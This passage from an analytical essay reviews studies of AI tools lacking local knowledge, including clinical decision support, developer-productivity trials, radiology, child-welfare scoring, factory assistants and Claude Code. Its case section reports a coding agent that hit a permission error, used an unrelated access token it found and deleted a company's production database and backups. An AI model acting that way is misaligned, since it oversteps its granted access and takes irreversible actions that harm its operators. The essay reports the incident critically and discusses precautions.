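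If somebody can write down local practice, a tool doesn't need to learn it from thousands of examples. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, wrote it down for AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. The prompt gives OpenAI's GPT-4o information about Penda, summaries of the relevant clinical guidelines, and examples of errors and how serious they are. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no concern and a yellow bell if it has advice. For a serious concern, it shows a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge but may overrule.

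Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reported figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and still occurred in about 49% of visits with it.

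Much of the work went into fitting the tool to the clinics:

- At first, it raised too many red alerts about missing parts of a patient's history. Following them all would have required clinicians to change how they took notes too drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold.
- Clinicians' feedback helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't do.
- An early design checked the notes only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the treatment, and it was awkward to take the advice back. Penda changed the tool to run as soon as the clinician finished each part of the record.
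- Replies were slow once many clinicians used the tool at once, so engineers reduced the average delay to less than three seconds.

Even then, clinicians ignored many alerts. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians for whom the tool recorded alerts without displaying them. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. It also asked clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had left to write them during the visit. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

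The benefits also seemed to grow. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% in the main period, which Korom and colleagues treat as evidence for the coaching. But the tool had also become faster and better adjusted in the meantime, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap. For errors in ordering tests, the benefit was slightly larger in the first month. Coaching probably helped, but the trial can't separate its effect from that of the repairs to the tool.

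Comparing error rates across the final colours of the tool's responses directly tests whether a warning separates good decisions from bad ones. The table shows the share of visits in which physicians found an error, including visits where the clinician couldn't see the colour.

| Part of the visit | Final response red | Final response yellow | Final response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
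| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. Physicians still found a treatment error in a third of green visits. They found no significant error in about a third of visits with an unresolved red alert about treatment, so some of the clinicians who ignored an alert were probably right. A network that ranks clinicians by unresolved alerts, as Penda did, should check some of these cases before it treats a high rate as a fault.

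The physicians judged only the written notes, and didn't always agree about what counted as an error. A tool that prompts clinicians to write more can make a visit look better even if the care is the same, which may partly explain why errors in history-taking fell most. Eight days later, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians.

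The trial also didn't compare AI Consult with a version without its local guidelines, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement they caused. The account of the early versions is still persuasive evidence that some bad advice came from missing local knowledge. Requesting a test that none of the clinics can do is bad advice however much medicine the model knows, and Penda's staff could correct it once because the same limit applied to every visit. The tool would still lack any fact about an individual patient that nobody had entered in the notes.

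### Programmers who know their own code

Experienced programmers are almost the opposite of novice support agents, since they may know why a strange line of code exists when nobody has written the reason down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools helped such programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each.

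The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly chose whether the developers could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. Developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. People can therefore use a tool for weeks and still misjudge whether it helps them, so a plant shouldn't rely on its fitters' impressions alone.

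Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. One was that developers relied on undocumented knowledge of the code that the AI tools lacked. One developer described a line that had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case. The model didn't know about this case, and it was hard to explain to it. Another developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong place. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

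Developers rated their tasks beforehand, and AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on tasks they could do from memory. This also suggests that missing local knowledge contributed to the slowdown. But it could happen even if the tool lacked no knowledge, because someone who already knows what to type gains little from help. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to give reliable results for subgroups. The evidence for the role of local knowledge is therefore plausible expert testimony rather than a measured effect. A direct test would be to give the tool a maintainer's notes for a random half of the tasks.

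Some local knowledge is in the code, where an AI tool can find it. One developer asked Cursor how his project tested a certain kind of change, and it found a helper function that he hadn't known existed. A tool that can search the whole project may fill gaps in even an expert's knowledge.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these results alongside the original one:

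| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI speeds developers up, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take him two hours with AI and 20 without.

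Such choices can hide most of the benefit. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 70% of them and 90% on the rest. The average saving is 34%, but if developers submit only the first kind of task, the experiment will measure 10%. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. It also found it hard to measure time when developers ran several AI agents at once. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates savings of 5% to 25%, though its author deliberately chose some assumptions that favour a large effect.

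Given the follow-up, the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The follow-up is less informative about local knowledge, because METR didn't measure what the tools still lacked. The newer agents may have helped by finding more of the context already in the code, or by doing routine work so quickly that developers had time to correct the agents' mistakes. Either could save time even if only the developer knew the reason for the strange line of code.

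### What a tool can learn from a site

The kind of knowledge each job requires is a reasonable explanation for much of the contrast between the 34% gain for novice support agents and the 19% loss for expert programmers. But the studies used different tools and measured different things, so the difference between the two figures is not a measure of local knowledge.

Many support agents answer similar questions and often learn within minutes whether an answer worked, so a useful reply appears in the records many times, next to its result. Penda's guidelines and equipment shortages affect many of its more than 1,000 daily visits, so a few lines in a prompt can improve thousands of decisions. By contrast, the reason for one odd line of code may matter only when somebody tries to delete it, perhaps once in ten years.

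Having many records is not enough if they contain the wrong outcome. Epic had data on many patients, but its first model was trained on billing codes and clinicians' orders, so it learned to predict something other than who was developing sepsis. A customer support tool could go wrong similarly if, for example, agents mark a problem as resolved whenever a customer gives up. Practices can also change, so an assistant trained on last year's chats may keep recommending a refund policy that the company has dropped.

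For the sealed bearings, the missing record is a bigger obstacle than the small number of cases. Suppose the plant had recorded just five swaps, kept those pumps running, and seen four of them fail. If sealed bearings were as safe as the originals, of which about 2% fail, the chance of at least four failures in five would be about one in a million. Engineers could spot the pattern, and so could the assistant if its inputs included the right field. Without the record, even 500 swaps would only lower the average score for every pump.

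A plant's engineers could use Penda's shadow mode to find out what the fitters can add. For the first few months, the assistant would record its advice without displaying it, while the fitters recorded their own predictions for each pump and a reason whenever they expected trouble. The engineers could then see how the assistant performs at the new site before anyone relies on it, and they would have the independent judgements they need for a deferral rule. The fitters' reasons might also include the first written mention of a sealed bearing.

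## Workplace observation, surveys and case reports

Override records can show that a fitter disagreed with the assistant, but they seldom show why the assistant lacked the fact he relied on. Researchers can find out by watching people work, interviewing them or reconstructing a failure. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues for such methods because most research on people and AI tests isolated decisions in a laboratory or online, whereas time pressure, scarce resources and organisational rules shape decisions at work. At the chemical plant, an observer might see the fitter install a sealed bearing, skip the maintenance form because the program is slow, and mention the swap to a colleague.

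These methods can't show how often tools lack local facts. Researchers study the workplaces that let them in, and people in interviews tend to remember striking cases. Published failures are probably even less typical. If missing local facts caused 10% of all failures, and these failures were five times as likely as others to be published because they make a good story, they would make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, of published failures.

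### Tools built on experts' answers

Developers train tools that read scans on past scans paired with the right answers, which they call ground truth labels. These labels are often experts' opinions. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months following 23 managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital as they assessed five such tools. Most of the managers also worked as radiologists.

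All five tools had impressive published results, and all five did badly in the hospital's own pilots. The brain tumour tool, for example, marked part of a patient's scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The managers then compared how the developers had built each tool with how radiologists work:

| Tool | Published accuracy score (1 is perfect) | What the managers noticed |
|---|---|---|
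| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | The developers may have used different standards from the hospital's |
| Outline of a brain tumour | 0.79 to 0.91 | The training images were cleaner than the hospital's |
| Cancer on a mammogram | 0.93 | Radiologists in the developers' study had not seen patients' earlier scans |
| Cancer on an ultrasound | 0.88 | The tool used two cropped images and no other clinical facts |
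| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | The hospital wanted to class one condition differently |

The chest X-ray tool is the simplest case of missing local knowledge. It labelled an enlarged heart as abnormal, but the managers changed that label to normal for their pilot, which altered how many patients moved to the front of the queue. Like the plant's meaning of a "critical" pump, this is a local definition that somebody can write down. How experts use earlier scans and other clinical facts is harder to reproduce. Lebovitz and colleagues call this know-how, and argue that labels record only an expert's conclusion.

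Lebovitz and colleagues give two accounts of where the mammogram labels came from. They write that experts labelled the scans without seeing the earlier ones, but their summary of the tools says the labels came from biopsies. If the summary is right, the radiologists were only compared with the tool, and the missing scans would have lowered their score without making the labels less accurate. Either way, the tool's published lead of 0.11 over radiologists is a poor guide to how it compares with a radiologist who has the full file.

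The pilots also don't prove that missing know-how caused the poor results. The hospital judged the tools against its own radiologists' opinions, and the managers found that those opinions varied too. When the tool and a radiologist disagreed about a child's bone age, no independent test could settle which was right. Differences in images or measurement standards could also explain some of the failures.

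The managers nevertheless took three of the five tools further. They considered their existing way of measuring brain tumours so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on it. They also accepted false alarms from the chest X-ray tool, because it only reordered the queue and a radiologist would still make every diagnosis. Whether a gap matters therefore depends partly on what an organisation uses the tool for.

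A hiring tool raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good employee before a program can learn to find one. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, spent two years observing developers who were building a system to help a large international organisation choose job candidates. The developers initially wanted to keep the organisation's own experts out of the process, but they alternated between excluding the experts' knowledge and bringing it back in, and ended with a method that combined it with machine learning. The study shows that developers may need local experts even when they set out to replace the experts' judgement with patterns in data, though one project can't show that the combined method produced better hires.

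### What a child-welfare score leaves out

The call workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* were less likely to follow a risk score when a software fault had made it wrong, but the data didn't show how they managed this. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) examined this question at the same agency, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The researchers interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and watched all but two of them at work. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be placed outside the home. Supervisors have to go through an override procedure to close a report scored 18 or more without an investigation.

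Workers described several facts that the tool had missed:

- One high score seemed to come mainly from a father's record. The worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the agency overrode the score.
- One low score took no account of a relative who was visiting the child. The caller's description of the relative was worrying, so the agency investigated.
- Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other again and again. Each report can raise the score, even if the child is in no more danger.

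The tool could take the father into account if it had a field for who has contact with the child. A caller's motive is harder to record, because the worker infers it from the conversation and may be wrong. A parent in a custody dispute can also be reporting real abuse. Kawakami and colleagues didn't follow the children afterwards, so their study describes how workers corrected the score but not how often the corrections were right.

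The agency had already tried to put some of this knowledge into the tool. Since 2018, workers have been able to enter a broad type of allegation, such as neglect or conflict between parent and child. But "conflict" covers both an ordinary argument and a dangerous one, so workers still had to judge the details.

The workers also had to guess which facts the score already took into account. The tool's designers had deliberately told them little about how it worked, fearing that they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Many workers believed that adding people to a report raised the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators does raise it, but each additional child lowers it. Another worker said that the allegations had no effect, then added new ones and saw the score rise. A worker who wrongly thinks the score leaves out a fact may count that fact twice, as a fitter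 would if he corrected for a danger already included in the assistant's estimate. Some workers tested the tool by leaving out a family member, running the score again and comparing the results.

Workers sometimes knew a fact that the tool lacked but didn't act on it. An analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, and some workers believed that too many would get them into trouble and said they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgement. Workers had to explain each override in writing, which could have given the agency a useful record of what the tool lacked. But they said the replies usually explained why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one said, and some stopped giving feedback.

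GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that these workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities that the tool's scores alone would have produced. One worker, for instance, disregarded a prison sentence from ten years earlier. Rittenhouse and co-authors, in a study accepted in 2026, found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children in both investigations and removals from home. The findings are compatible because the first study compares the workers' decisions with the tool's scores alone, while the second compares decisions made with and without the tool. Neither study shows how much of the reduction came from facts that only the workers knew.

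### Why workers may keep what they know

An organisation could try to collect such facts before a tool needs them. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024), in *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, spent two years trying this at two European detergent factories. They tested four versions of an assistant and analysed 251 comments from about 40 operators, managers and technicians. In the first version, a researcher played the assistant over a headset. The last version used a language model that searched the factory's documents and operators' reports, and displayed the two kinds of source separately.

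The factories clearly needed something like this. One operator had restarted a stopped line by pouring water over a canister, a trick that wasn't in any manual. The standard working instructions at one factory dated from about 2003. One participant estimated that operators lost a few hours a week to problems someone had already solved, and another put the loss at about half an hour a day for each line.

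Operators and managers gave different reasons why this knowledge didn't spread:

- **Position and pride.** Managers believed that some experienced operators hid what they knew to protect their position. Some operators denied holding anything back. Others were proud of their own methods and doubted that these would work for anyone else.
- **Surveillance.** Operators worried that managers would use the data to judge them. Somebody put a sticker over a camera that tracked operators' movements, although the workers' council had approved it and the tracking was anonymous.
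- **Effort.** Operators said that running the line left no time for reports. Managers said that operators were often idle.
- **Doubts about the system.** Operators had seen managers introduce tools without committing to them, and saw little point in writing reports for a system that didn't work reliably.

Thoughtworks' *The missing link in autonomous decision-making* adds that experts may hear that AI will "streamline" the workforce while their employer asks them to hand over the knowledge that makes them hard to replace. Thoughtworks is a consultancy and its article promotes a way of managing this knowledge, but a fitter who expects to lose his job to the assistant does have a good reason not to share what he knows about the bearing.

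Operators were much more willing to share solutions to breakdowns than advice on tuning a machine. Breakdowns delay everyone, and their solutions are often easy to state. Tuning depends on the temperature of the room, the raw materials and an operator's feel for the line, so it is closer to what Collins calls somatic knowledge. Kernan Freire and colleagues therefore concentrated on breakdowns. This choice was sensible for a trial that needed operators' support, but it left less evidence on whether an assistant can collect the more tacit knowledge involved in tuning.

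Most tests lasted half an hour or less, and nobody used the assistant for long in ordinary work. The comments are good evidence of what people feared and wanted, but they don't reliably show what people would do after a year. One participant said the system would become useless if nobody updated it, and another said updating had been the biggest challenge with earlier tools because it took so many hours.

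In the final version, a language model checked each new report for faulty reasoning and conflicts with existing knowledge, and an authorised employee could then approve it. This should catch many mistakes. But at the chemical plant, a report that a pump has a sealed bearing would conflict with the parts list, and the report may be right. Such a conflict should go to someone who can look at the pump.

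### When a coding agent stops to ask

Some local knowledge reaches a tool only during a task, when the tool asks a question or a user interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including those in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. According to CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, Claude Code stops for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* compares the hardest tasks with simple ones instead, and reports that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the hardest. Both claims may be true.

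Darwin AI also lists the most common reasons for stopping:

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude Code | To gather diagnostic information | 21% |
| Claude Code | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| User | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| User | The agent seemed slow or stuck | 17% |
| User | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

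Agents in real use therefore do ask questions, although the benchmarks alone might suggest otherwise. Nearly a third of interruptions also gave the agent something it didn't have. But the figures can't show whether Claude Code asked when it most needed to. HiL-Bench can measure the share of gaps a model finds because the testers planted them, whereas nobody has a list of the gaps in millions of ordinary tasks.

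Users' habits make the figures even harder to interpret. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* notes that interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when it matters. That is plausible, but users who approve fewer steps may also miss more mistakes.

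If 32% of experienced users' interruptions supply missing context, a rough calculation suggests that these users supply it in about 3% of turns. If they notice half of all the gaps, the true rate is about 6% of turns. If they notice a tenth, it is about 30%. The interruption data would be the same in both cases. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in presenting its stops as a safety feature, but an independent researcher with the same records couldn't see the unnoticed gaps either. To estimate how many there are, someone who knows the project would have to review a random sample of finished tasks, including those that nobody interrupted.

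### Three failures and their causes

When an AI tool's failure becomes public, people can look for the fact it was missing. They can easily overstate that fact's importance, because almost any mistake looks like a lack of information once the outcome is known.

In November 2021, the US property company Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, a business that used an algorithm to help buy houses and resell them within months. Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter and planned to cut 25% of its staff. One popular explanation is that sellers knew things about their houses that weren't in the algorithm's data. Suppose two houses have identical records, but one is worth $300,000 and the other $260,000 because of a noisy neighbour. An offer of $280,000 for each is right on average. But only the owner of the cheaper house has a reason to accept, so the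 company loses $20,000 on every house it buys.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, instead blamed the company's inability to forecast house prices accurately enough several months ahead. Its resales had been unusually profitable in the spring, but by the autumn it expected large losses. Sellers' private knowledge would have cost Zillow money in both seasons, so that knowledge can't easily explain the change. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Zillow had made offers above its algorithms' and analysts' valuations to buy more houses.

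Zillow showed signs of trouble before the closure. In the third quarter it bought about 9,700 houses and sold only about 3,000. In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts because it couldn't renovate houses fast enough. Unrecorded defects may have added to the losses, but a poor forecast and a decision to grow quickly seem to have mattered more. Zillow responded by leaving the business, so nobody learned whether better facts about each house would have saved it.

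*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of an experiment with the testing company Andon Labs, is more informative because it records what the tool had been told. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It tried to sell Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. It may have lacked this local knowledge at first, but it carried on after a customer told it about the fridge. It also gave Anthropic's employees a discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. When someone pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

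In those cases, people supplied the missing fact, but the advice or behaviour still didn't improve. De Silva and colleagues found the same weakness when models kept choosing the familiar repair after the conditions had reversed. Other losses did involve missing information, such as when Claudius priced metal cubes without first checking what they cost.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic thought the required checks were among the most useful changes, but it changed the model, tools and procedures together, so it is unclear how much each one helped. Claudius still made mistakes that had little to do with local facts. For example, it considered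 a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

In a much more serious case in April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database. According to Thoughtworks, a coding agent was working in a test environment when it hit a permission error. It found a valid access token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and used it to issue a delete command. The token also gave access to live systems, but the agent lacked this information. The command deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

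Thoughtworks uses the case to show the danger of missing business context, but the public account by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, supports a different reading. He wrote that his company had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't realised that it could delete data either. If so, no employee knew the missing fact, and asking staff for unwritten knowledge wouldn't have uncovered it. The hosting company's systems determined what the token could do.

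The agent also had good reasons to stop. It had run into an error, the token was in a file unrelated to its task, and deletion is hard to undo. By Crane's account, the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the command would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. It could therefore have recognised that it was missing a fact, unlike the assistant that was wrong about the bearing. The hosting company later recovered the data. Crane had an interest in blaming his suppliers, but his account suggests precautions that don't depend on the agent knowing more: a token that can do only one job, a delay before deletions take effect, and backups in a separate place. These limit the damage from any mistaken guess, including one about a fact that nobody at the company knows.

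### Surveys of managers

Surveys reach many more organisations than an observer can visit, so they may help show how common these problems are. In *Bionic business still needs human judgement* (Sohrabi), a vice-president of the software company SAS reports research by SAS and the market research firm IDC. Inadequate context was the most common reason that South African respondents gave for overriding AI recommendations, and 35.1% of them cited it.

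The column doesn't give the number of respondents, the question's wording or the other possible answers. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, and with 400 about five. "Inadequate context" could mean that the tool lacked a local fact, that the user wrote a vague request, or that the tool didn't explain its answer. The figure is also a share of people, so someone who overrides a tool once a year counts as much as someone who does it every day. It doesn't measure whether the overrides were right.

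The finding agrees with what practitioners told O'Donncha and colleagues about why they overrode a maintenance agent, so it is believable as a common complaint. It can't support an estimate of how often tools lack context. SAS sells software for managing data and AI, and it benefits if companies decide they need more of both. The same column reports that organisations with "trustworthy AI practices" were 15 times more likely to report strong returns, but well-run companies may simply be better both at adopting such practices and at earning returns.

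The far more famous claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many news stories turned this into a 95% failure rate for pilots. Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly described projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They describe the results as directionally accurate because they relied on interviews rather than company reports.

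The report's own figures don't support the claim about pilots. About 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. Most of the 95% had therefore never run a pilot. Among those that had, the success rate was

5% / 20% = 25%

General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, which sells AI training, also criticised the narrow definition of success, which could leave out benefits such as time saved. A tool that shows no measurable profit within a few months may still pay off later.

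The interviewees' complaints are more relevant to local knowledge than the figure is. They said that tools forgot corrections, repeated mistakes and needed the same background information every time. Challapally and colleagues conclude that this failure to learn is the main reason projects stall. The interviews make it a plausible reason, but the study didn't compare similar projects with and without tools that remember. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends agents with memory as the solution.

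A survey could produce better evidence by asking about particular decisions. Each respondent would describe the last recommendation they overrode, the fact they thought the tool lacked, whether anyone had recorded it, and what happened next. Researchers could then check some of the answers against the organisation's records. They would also need to sample accepted recommendations, because a fitter who never learned about the sealed bearing would accept the tool's recommendation and have no override to report.
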